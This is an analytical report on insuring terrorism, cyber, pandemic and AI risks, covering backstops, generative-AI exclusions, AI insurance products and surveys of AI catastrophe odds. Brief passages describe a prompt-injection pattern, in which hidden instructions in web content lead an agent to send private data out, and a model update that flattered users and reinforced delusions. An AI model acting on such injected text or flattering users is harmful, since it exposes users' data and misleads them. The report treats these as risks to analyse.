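Insurance claims from the September 11, 2001 attacks came to about $60 billion in today's money. Reinsurers paid around two thirds of that, according to the Federal Insurance Office, and then began to exclude terrorism from the cover they sold to insurers. Without reinsurance, insurers would have had to cover the losses from another attack alone, so they added exclusions too.

Where cover was still available, it cost far more and the limits were much lower. O'Hare Airport in Chicago had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks it could get only $150 million of cover, for $6.9 million, so each dollar of cover cost about 276 times as much. Many bank loans require the borrower to be insured, and Trout and colleagues say that the lack of cover grounded airlines and halted large construction projects.

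Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to business customers, who are free to decline it, and it promises that the government will share the losses. Webel (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, testimony to Congress by a specialist at its research service, explains how the program would pay:

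1. The Treasury Secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism and caused more than $5 million of losses.
2. The industry's insured losses from certified attacks that year pass a trigger of $200 million.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums in the eligible kinds of business insurance.
4. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible.
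5. When total insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more.

An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums has a deductible of $200 million. If an attack costs it $700 million, it pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury pays the other $400 million.

Insurers pay no premium for this protection. The Treasury instead recovers money afterward through a surcharge on business insurance. How much it must recover depends on a threshold, $58.7 billion for 2026. If the insurers' own payments fall short of that threshold, or of the total insured losses where these are smaller, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of the difference. Here are two invented attacks, in billions of dollars:

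| Insured losses | Deductibles of the insurers affected | Insurers pay | Treasury pays | Treasury must recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 40 | 52 | 48 | 9.4 |

The Treasury would make money on the smaller attack, but on the larger one it would recover about a fifth of what it paid, unless the Secretary chose to collect more. If losses were $150 billion, insured businesses would bear the last $50 billion.

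Congress meant the program to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built up capital. It has extended the program four times and shifted more of the risk to insurers, whose deductible has risen from 7 to 20 percent. The current law expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend the program through 2034 and raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed a different version without opposition on September 28, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). No attack has been certified, and the program has never paid a claim.

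The program may not help with the worst attacks. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, and most business policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage whatever the cause. An insurer that excludes damage from a radiation leak can therefore also exclude damage from a terrorist's radioactive bomb. The Treasury only shares the cost of claims that insurers pay, so it pays nothing when a policy excludes the damage.

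Britain had faced the same problem a decade earlier. After the IRA bombed the Baltic Exchange in London in April 1992, reinsurers said they would stop covering terrorism against commercial property in Britain. The government and the insurers set up a mutual reinsurer called Pool Re in 1993. Its members sell terrorism cover to their customers, pay the first part of any losses, and pay Pool Re to cover the rest. If Pool Re's fund runs out, the British Treasury provides whatever more it needs, and Pool Re repays the money over time.

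Pool Re collects premiums before an attack and pays the Treasury for its guarantee, while the American program charges only afterward. Pool Re has covered chemical, biological and nuclear attacks since 2003. It has paid for several bombings, including Manchester in 1996, without needing the guarantee.

### Cyberattacks

When the NotPetya malware spread in June 2017, many of the companies it hit had property policies that neither clearly covered nor excluded such an attack. Merck's insurers refused its $1.4 billion claim, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts by governments. The US and British governments had blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It reasoned that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare, and that insurers had barely changed the wording even though they knew about cyberattacks by states. An appeals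 court agreed in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez settled a similar $100 million dispute with Zurich in 2022.

In 2019 Lloyd's tried to end this silent coverage by telling its underwriters to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. In 2022 it told them that, from March 2023, standalone cyber policies must exclude certain attacks by states as well as war. The rule targets attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself, which are also the ones most likely to affect many customers at once. Gen Re notes that the policy must also set out a sound basis for attributing an attack to a state. Attribution can take longer than a company with no working computers can wait for its money. The US and Britain took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya.

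Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers are profitable partly because of exclusions and sub-limits for catastrophes. This weakens his argument that they price catastrophic cyber risk well, because their claims record provides no evidence about losses they have declined to cover.

The American terrorism program can share cyber losses, but only if the Treasury certifies the attack. To be certified, an attack must have been intended to coerce the American population or influence the US government. NotPetya would probably have failed that test, because its target was Ukraine and Merck's computers were collateral damage. In the opinion article *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, the actuary Hermann questions whether a program designed for physical attacks can serve as a backstop for catastrophic cyberterrorism. The think tank FDD (2026) told the Treasury that terrorism probably accounts for only a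 fraction of the cyber risk that companies want to insure, and called for a separate federal reinsurance program.

### Pandemics

Many American insurers added a virus exclusion to their business policies in 2006, after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Others relied on wording that covered lost income only if the property had suffered physical damage. When governments closed businesses in 2020, most American courts accepted that a closure was not physical damage. But the UK Supreme Court ruled in January 2021 that British insurers had to pay under many policies covering disease or government closures.

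Pandemics were hard to insure because the losses were correlated, with many businesses losing money at once. An industry estimate put small American businesses' losses during the pandemic closures at more than $200 billion a month, when all the country's property and casualty insurers together had about $800 billion of capital to back every policy they had sold. Spreading the risk across regions would not have helped, because most of the world closed at the same time.

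In May 2020, members of Congress proposed a Pandemic Risk Insurance Act modeled on the terrorism program. The government would have paid 95 percent of losses above the insurers' deductibles, with a cap of $750 billion a year. The insurers' 5 percent share could have reached $37.5 billion a year, plus deductibles. Insurance trade groups opposed the bill and proposed that the government carry the whole risk, with insurers only helping to sell and administer the cover. Congress passed neither plan.

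The government paid for much of the damage anyway. Its Paycheck Protection Program lent businesses about $800 billion and later forgave most of the loans. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a government can't credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster, so it always carries some of the risk. Without a formal backstop, it collects no premium for carrying that risk and sets no conditions in advance.

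### What a backstop does to the price

A backstop cuts off part of the insurer's largest losses. Take the earlier flood, with its 1 percent yearly chance of costing the insurer $100 million and its premium of $11,150 for each of the 1,000 houses. Suppose the state now pays 80 percent of losses above $20 million. The insurer's largest loss falls to $36 million, and its price depends on what the state charges:

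| Per house, per year | No backstop | Free backstop | Backstop priced at its expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's expected loss | $1,000 | $360 | $360 |
| Payment to the state | $0 | $0 | $640 |
| Expenses | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Cost of capital | $9,900 | $3,564 | $3,564 |
| Premium | $11,150 | $4,174 | $4,814 |

The free backstop saves each homeowner $6,976, but only $640 is the state's expected cost. The rest is the cost of capital that the insurer no longer needs. The state can tax or borrow after a flood instead of setting money aside beforehand, so it can charge the full expected cost of the backstop and still make insurance much cheaper. Taxpayers then bear the risk, and the table does not include a cost for that risk.

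The backstop also gives the insurer less reason to worry about ambiguity. If the chance of the flood is somewhere between 0.5 and 2 percent, the backstop narrows the range of the insurer's expected loss per house from $500–$2,000 to $180–$720. In *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, testimony from the same hearing as Webel's, Sartain (2025) makes the related argument that the terrorism program allows each insurer to quantify its exposure and offer cover by limiting what it can lose.

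A backstop can also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a barrier would halve the chance of the flood and cost $300 per house each year. Without the backstop, the barrier reduces the insurer's expected claims by $500 per house, so the savings on claims could fund a discount that pays for the barrier. With the free backstop, expected claims fall by only $180, because most of the barrier's benefit now goes to the state.

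A state could correct this by charging less to those who are more careful, but it often charges everyone by a crude formula. The US government set its fee for covering a nuclear plant by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout (2024) points out that this gave the operator no reason to run the plant more safely once it was built. The terrorism program's surcharge would fall on all eligible business policies, even those of customers who had declined terrorism cover, so a warehouse owner in Nebraska could help pay for an attack on a Manhattan office tower.

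Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. That label is too strong for small and medium attacks, where the Treasury must recover more than it pays, but fairer for the largest ones. The deductible and the insurer's 20 percent share preserve some of the incentive to be careful, and a business that expects a government rescue may be careless even without a formal program.

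### Prices and take-up since 2002

Terrorism insurance has become cheaper under the American program. Webel cites survey data in which the median terrorism premium fell from more than 7 percent of a business's property premium in 2003 to around 3 percent a decade later. In more recent Treasury data, it was 2.5 to 3 percent where the insurer charged separately. Insurers made no separate charge for 30 to 35 percent of the cover.

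Between 60 and 80 percent of business customers have terrorism cover, depending on the measure. The Federal Insurance Office found some decline in its 2026 report but couldn't tell whether it was related to terrorism or to changes in the wider insurance market. Most of the policies exclude nuclear, biological and chemical attacks, so businesses are less well protected than they appear from these rates.

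The Office estimates that insurers, excluding those that companies own to cover themselves, earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2025. The September 11 attacks would cost them roughly that much today. Any premiums they have kept are part of the capital that backs all their policies, including those for hurricanes and fires, rather than a separate fund for the next attack.

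It is hard to say how much of the fall in price the program caused. Insurers' capital roughly doubled after inflation between 2002 and 2024, from $523 billion to $1.08 trillion, and there was no attack on the scale of September 11. Either could have lowered prices without government help.

The closest thing to an experiment came when Congress let the program lapse for 12 days around the start of 2015. Insurers had written exclusions that would apply if the program ended, and these took effect. This suggests that many insurers would at first withdraw without a backstop, but 12 days is too short to show whether competitors would have stepped in. Some might have, since about a quarter of terrorism-only policies in 2024 were sold outside the program, without federal support.

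### What a refusal says about the odds

An insurer may refuse a risk even if it considers the loss very unlikely. Suppose Gen Re's insurer were certain that the attack on the coding assistant had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would be $800,000 a year, or $200 for each of the 4,000 customers. They already pay an average of $15,000, so they would probably agree to pay the extra $200. But the insurer still couldn't pay $8 billion if the attack happened, so it would have to refuse the risk unless it had a sub-limit or a backstop.

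Insurers are more likely to refuse coverage when a risk is ambiguous. If a customer's chance of a $2 million loss could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is between $2 and $2,000. The insurer may decide that it can't justify any price, even though the loss is unlikely even at the top of that range.

Webel quotes a 2008 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that insurers would not cover nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks because the risk was uncertain and the losses could be catastrophic. Insurers could have both reasons without believing that such an attack was likely.

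The withdrawal after September 11 is harder to interpret, because insurers surely came to think that large attacks were more likely. But that can't explain all of it. If O'Hare's premiums had reflected only the chance of losing the full insured amount, that chance would have risen from 1 in 6,000 a year to 1 in 22. Insurers also reduced cover and raised prices for risks unrelated to terrorism, such as fires and storms, because the attacks had used up capital they needed for all their policies.

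Workers' compensation, which pays employees who are injured at work, shows that insurers' willingness to cover a risk depends on more than how likely they think it is. State laws require it to cover terrorism, with no limit on the insurer's liability and no exclusion for nuclear or chemical attacks. Insurers sell it with the backing of the federal program, and collected about $69 billion in workers' compensation premiums in 2025. An insurer that covers a factory's workers against a chemical attack may exclude the same attack from the factory's property policy, even though the chance of the attack is the same.

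## How are insurers treating AI risk now?

Most standard business insurance policies predate the widespread use of generative AI and don't mention it. If a company's chatbot defames someone, or a part that AI helped design injures a worker, an ordinary liability policy may have to pay. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI", by analogy with the silent coverage of cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, was silent in March 2026. Many insurers are now preparing to exclude AI from these policies, and a few are selling separate cover for it.

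### Three optional exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms that most American insurers use for general liability insurance. This insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach any of three ISO exclusions for harm that arises out of generative AI:

| Form | What the policy no longer covers |
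|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

ISO's definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. An insurer could refuse to pay even when the AI is only slightly linked to the harm. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and nothing else on the job, and that estimate contributes to a later claim.

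The definition doesn't always make clear which systems it includes. To show why insurers are worried, Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line. It approves a whole defective batch, so one mistake leads to thousands of identical claims. But a camera that only accepts or rejects parts may not be "generative", and a court would have to decide whether a rejection counts as a response.

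Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley has one for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it excludes claims arising from any use or development of AI, and from a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

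### Filings are not policies

American insurers generally file new forms with state regulators before using them. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed exclusions by April.

A record in force means that an insurer may use the exclusion in that state. An insurer that files three forms in 49 states and the District of Columbia could account for 150 records, so 16 such insurers could produce the total. Each might attach the exclusion to thousands of policies or to none. The records therefore don't establish the claim in the title of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

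Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected this to become clearer as customers renewed their policies. She thought some insurers might be reluctant to use the forms because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell, and that others might cover AI for an extra premium.

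*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI damage from coverage. It describes the industry as regulating AI "by withdrawal", which is premature if nobody knows how often insurers use the approved exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he has an interest in keeping it available.

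Insurers have done most of this in response to ordinary claims. A study by the broker Gallagher found that AI lawsuits rose almost elevenfold from 2021 to 2025, with patents, copyright and misuse of personal data among the main subjects. CG 40 48 removes cover only for claims of roughly this kind. CG 40 47 is broad enough to remove cover for deaths in an AI catastrophe too, but an insurer might choose it just to avoid many small claims.

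### Policies that do cover AI

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, found 14 products that cover AI explicitly. Start-ups design and sell several of them, while Lloyd's syndicates or other insurers bear the losses. Four examples show the range:

| Seller | What the policy responds to | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI product performs worse than its maker guaranteed | 2018 |
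| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures, including hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact) | April 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Hallucinations, leaked data and infringement of intellectual property by AI agents | July 2025 |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to a deepfake | December 2025 |

If a software maker guarantees that its model will catch 95 percent of fraudulent payments and the model catches only 90 percent, the maker owes its customers compensation. Under an arrangement like Munich Re's, the insurer covers that cost. Armilla and AIUC sell liability insurance, which pays when someone makes a claim against the policyholder.

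A policy that covers an AI incident may cover only part of the buyer's loss. In 2024, criminals used a deepfaked video call to trick the engineering firm Arup into sending them $25 million. A policy for deepfake response might pay the costs of dealing with such an incident, but whether the firm got its money back would depend on its crime insurance.

Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover and AIUC up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. These limits fit lawsuits over faulty advice or leaked records, but they would make almost no difference in a catastrophe.

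Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where a product had any public position on a threat, it covered the threat in 53 percent of cases, excluded it in 20 percent, and was unclear in the rest. The 53 percent figure is not an estimate of how much AI risk insurers cover, since more than half of the products were included because they cover AI, and the coders relied on what sellers advertise, which may be more generous than the contracts.

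Insurers don't necessarily concentrate on the most common problems either. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system gradually gets worse as conditions change, but the records contained no cases of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The records probably understate drift, though, because a slow decline rarely makes the news.

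### Prices based on tests

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can't wait for claims data, because AI changes too quickly. They report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a year-old claim comes from a system that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's. They propose this formula instead:

premium = (severity × probability × usage × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

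Suppose a bank's AI agent will have 2 million conversations in a year, 1 in 100,000 will lead to a claim, and the average claim will cost $5,000. The expected loss is 20 × $5,000 = $100,000. The insurer might multiply this by 0.9 for good safeguards, by 1.5 because mistakes in finance are costly, and by 1.2 for the danger of simultaneous claims. That gives $162,000, and a 10 percent profit margin raises the premium to $180,000.

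Insurers would estimate the probability of failure from performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails at the kind of work it will do. They could estimate severity from the cost of similar human mistakes and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as they can. The model's provider could supply usage data. An audit would determine the discount for safeguards, and such discounts reach 25 percent in cyber insurance.

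Tests can measure common failures well, but they are less reliable for rare ones. If 10,000 test conversations produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is 30 times the rate in the example. Automated tests can be much larger, but the questions still have to resemble those customers will ask, and someone has to judge how many failures would lead to claims. The formula has no separate ambiguity load for these doubts.

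Trout and three of his coauthors work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and ties its policies to an audit against a standard called AIUC-1. They would benefit if the industry adopted this approach. The approach could still be sound, but there are no published claims records to test it against. Armilla and AIUC have been selling cover for less than two years, and Munich Re doesn't publish its losses on this kind of cover.

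### One defect, many claims

Leung and colleagues sort the 55 threats into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by AI policies | Hallucinations, copyright infringement, leaked data, bias | Most failures affect one customer, and the policy limits each claim |
| Silent | Employees using AI tools without permission | Older policies neither include nor exclude the loss |
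| Excluded | AI-generated drawings by architects and engineers | Some insurers have chosen not to cover the loss, though others might |
| Outside ordinary private insurance | Agents that are insecure by design, lies to investors about AI, failure of a widely used model | Each has a different obstacle |

An agent is insecure by design if it can read private data, take in untrusted content such as web pages, and send messages out. An attacker can hide instructions in the content that make the agent send back the data. The owner can prevent this by removing one of the three abilities, so Leung and colleagues think better design should come before insurance. Lies to investors are deliberate, and insurers have long refused to cover deliberate wrongdoing.

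Leung and colleagues consider only the third example a new problem for insurers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on) behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. A defect in one of these models could cause losses at thousands of insured companies at once, as with the corrupted coding assistant in Gen Re's example. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers such losses across many insurers.

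Trout and colleagues list possible causes other than a shared model, such as outages at the big cloud companies, malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and court rulings that make many AI users liable at the same time. Agents could also set each other off, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes.

None of this has yet produced a major insured loss. In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and reinforce delusions, but the company withdrew it within a week. Many software makers keep a second provider's model ready in case the first fails, and providers offer several models that don't all fail in the same way. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is still low or manageable, but expect it to grow quickly as companies give agents more important work.

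Insurers currently manage AI risk by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions and give hallucinations as one example. But hallucinations are a main reason to buy AI insurance. When a chatbot gives a customer false advice, the insurer might have to pay if the company set the chatbot up badly, but not if the model itself was at fault. Trout and colleagues admit that it is often impossible to tell which happened without detailed technical logs.

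The list of threats also limits what this mapping can show about AI catastrophe. Leung and colleagues took most of it from catalogues of software security problems, and only one of the 55 threats is about losses that hit many customers at once. They call a threat insurable if insurers can cover it up to a limit, so an insurable threat could still cause a loss much larger than that limit.

### Proposals for the largest losses

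Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, which they compare to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world. They expect almost no private cover for larger catastrophes, in which they include AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of control over an AI system. They accept that nobody can insure against human extinction, but think that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes might make extinction less likely.

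One proposal is to require AI developers to buy insurance. Trout thinks this would achieve little if the law required many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete on price, learn about the risk only as claims came in, and exclude the worst events. He would instead require a few leading developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, and bar them from using insurers they own to meet the requirement.

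Such cover might be very expensive. Trout expects any insurer willing to offer it to ask for more than 10 percent of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. For $1 billion of cover, that is over $100 million a year instead of $0.5 million to $5 million.

He therefore hopes that a requirement would lead developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Nuclear operators have one, and it charges safer plants lower premiums. Members of an AI mutual would have to pay for each other's accidents, which would give them a reason to share safety research and to object when one of them took too much risk.

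But a mutual of AI developers would spread losses poorly. The nuclear industry's $13 billion layer is spread over about 95 reactors, while five AI developers would each have to promise $2.6 billion to match it. The developers also use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's models might exist in the others'. The case for a mutual depends mainly on whether its members would police each other.

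The effect of insurance also depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless they are liable for it. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to show that the developer was careless, so an insurer can save money by helping its customer look careful. Trout prefers strict liability for catastrophes, as in nuclear power, where the operator pays whether or not it was careless. Under that rule, the insurer can save money only by reducing the harm.

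Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability would make people pay twice for the same protection. Many victims already have health insurance, and companies would raise their prices to cover the cost of extra liability insurance. This objection is stronger for everyday injuries than for a catastrophe, because losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the victims' own insurers can pay.

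Even strict liability stops deterring further harm once the damage exceeds what the company and its insurer can pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The developer would go bankrupt, so it has no financial reason to prevent an even higher toll. The article proposes punitive damages, and Trout and colleagues describe a version that applies to near misses. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. A court could add $1 billion, the expected loss from the worse outcome, while the company can still pay. But the court would have to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance, which is as hard for a judge as for an underwriter.

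The last proposal is for the state to cover losses above what the industry can pay, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government charge for this cover and set security requirements in return. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce. Leung and colleagues expect a state backstop to come last of the six arrangements they compare, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. They expect customers to arrange backup suppliers, and groups of similar companies to insure each other, well before then.

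### The record of cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that liability and insurance will make AI much safer, and base their case on cybersecurity. They wrote shortly after California passed a law that requires large AI companies to report their risks. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill that, unlike this law, focused on making those companies liable for harm.

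Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about insurance, but their own account of cyber insurers is not encouraging. For years, these insurers relied on annual questionnaires that customers often answered wrongly. Large insurers didn't set up a partnership to share data until 2021. Competition for customers made it hard to insist on basic precautions, such as a second login step, until a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021 drove up claims. Insurers and their customers also sometimes hid the findings of investigations to avoid lawsuits, so other companies couldn't learn from them. Citing Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout adds that insurers may exclude so much that the remaining cover is worth little.

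Trout and colleagues reply that some cyber insurers did much better than others. The gap in loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) between the best and worst 25 percent of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years among insured businesses, but by 250 percent across the economy. They take this as evidence that good insurers prevent losses. But an insurer can also get a low loss ratio by picking safer customers, and businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

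They also expect AI insurers to share data more easily, because a record of how often a model hallucinates doesn't help attackers the way details of a security hole can. Trout adds that even skeptics of regulation by insurance, including Schwarcz in earlier work, accept that specialized insurers can reduce losses. This concession supports a mutual insurer for a few developers more than ordinary AI policies.

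Cyber insurance can also encourage crime by making victims better able to pay ransoms. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI for similar reasons. The record of cyber insurance is therefore a closer guide to attacks that people carry out with AI than to accidents in a developer's own systems. Nuclear insurance may be a better comparison for those accidents, but nuclear inspectors deal with reactor designs that change over decades, while AI developers replace their models within months.

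## What estimates of AI catastrophe exist, and how were they obtained?

Researchers have gathered many estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe through surveys, forecasting tournaments and online platforms. The estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, also a computer scientist, puts it at effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

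The medians of large groups are closer together, but the groups often answered different questions. One group may have estimated the chance of any accident that kills 50 people, and another the chance of human extinction.

### The latest estimates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, about 1,400 members of the public and about 60 superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments). In May and June 2026, the panel considered two sizes of disaster, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

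The smaller disaster was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by the end of 2050 at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the median member of the public at 35 percent. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25 percent chance by 2031. For the experts, multiplying these figures gives about 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031, although multiplying medians is only approximate. The causes they expected most often were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

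The larger disaster was one directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or over 800 million, die by the end of it. Experts estimated its probability under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

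| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between the two cases as roughly fivefold. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Assuming rapid progress, experts gave a 15 percent chance of a disaster this large from any cause by 2100, so they expected AI to account for most of the danger. Some forecasters doubted that a disaster would get this large, because they expected smaller ones to make governments act first.

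An overall probability of catastrophe depends on how likely slow and rapid AI progress are. An earlier LEAP survey asked forecasters to predict what share of the panel would later classify AI progress as slow or rapid, so its figures are not probabilities of those scenarios. A forecaster could be certain that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow" without giving slow progress a 30 percent chance. Commenters on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, discussed the mistake of reading the figures as probabilities, and the institute revised its report.

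*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher figures for a nearer date. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using three rounds of the Delphi method, which AIR also used for terrorism. For each of up to 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by September 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage of similar weight, such as a global collapse of democracy.

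The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching the highest level if companies and governments took no new precautions. The average estimate was 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0 percent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, both fell to about 12 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent. We can't add these figures together because one disaster could count under several risks.

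These answers are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. A disaster that kills a million people or costs $100 billion would also meet LEAP's lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. Yet LEAP's experts gave about a 16 percent chance that any event would meet this threshold by 2031, less than Saeri's experts gave to dangerous capabilities alone. The gap may exist partly because Saeri and colleagues included intangible harms and did not require the harm to come from a single event. They also report means, which a few high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians.

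The response format may also have affected the results. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the points evenly, giving each of the five levels 20 percent. The highest averages in the study are close to 20 percent.

The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the threshold for deaths. Even at $1 million per life, a million deaths would be a $1 trillion loss. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

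Metaculus, a website that collects and scores its users' predictions, keeps a running estimate of the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. In March 2026 the mean was 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Scoring gives users a reason to be careful about most questions, but not about extinction, because no user would survive to be scored.

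### Two earlier projects

Many older discussions of AI risk rely on a tournament held in 2022 and a survey from 2023. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within groups of superforecasters or specialists. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, who debated and forecast again.

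The organizers of the forecasting tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so on such questions they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median specialist put it at 3 percent.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the last of these surveys, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted people who had published at six leading venues and received 2,778 responses. They randomly gave each person one of three questions about the chance that humanity would go extinct or suffer a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

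| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave a median twice as high. The 2022 survey produced the same medians, 5 and 10 percent, with about 150 people in each group. The estimates for losing control may be higher because naming a specific path to disaster makes the disaster easier to imagine.

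### Percentages and odds

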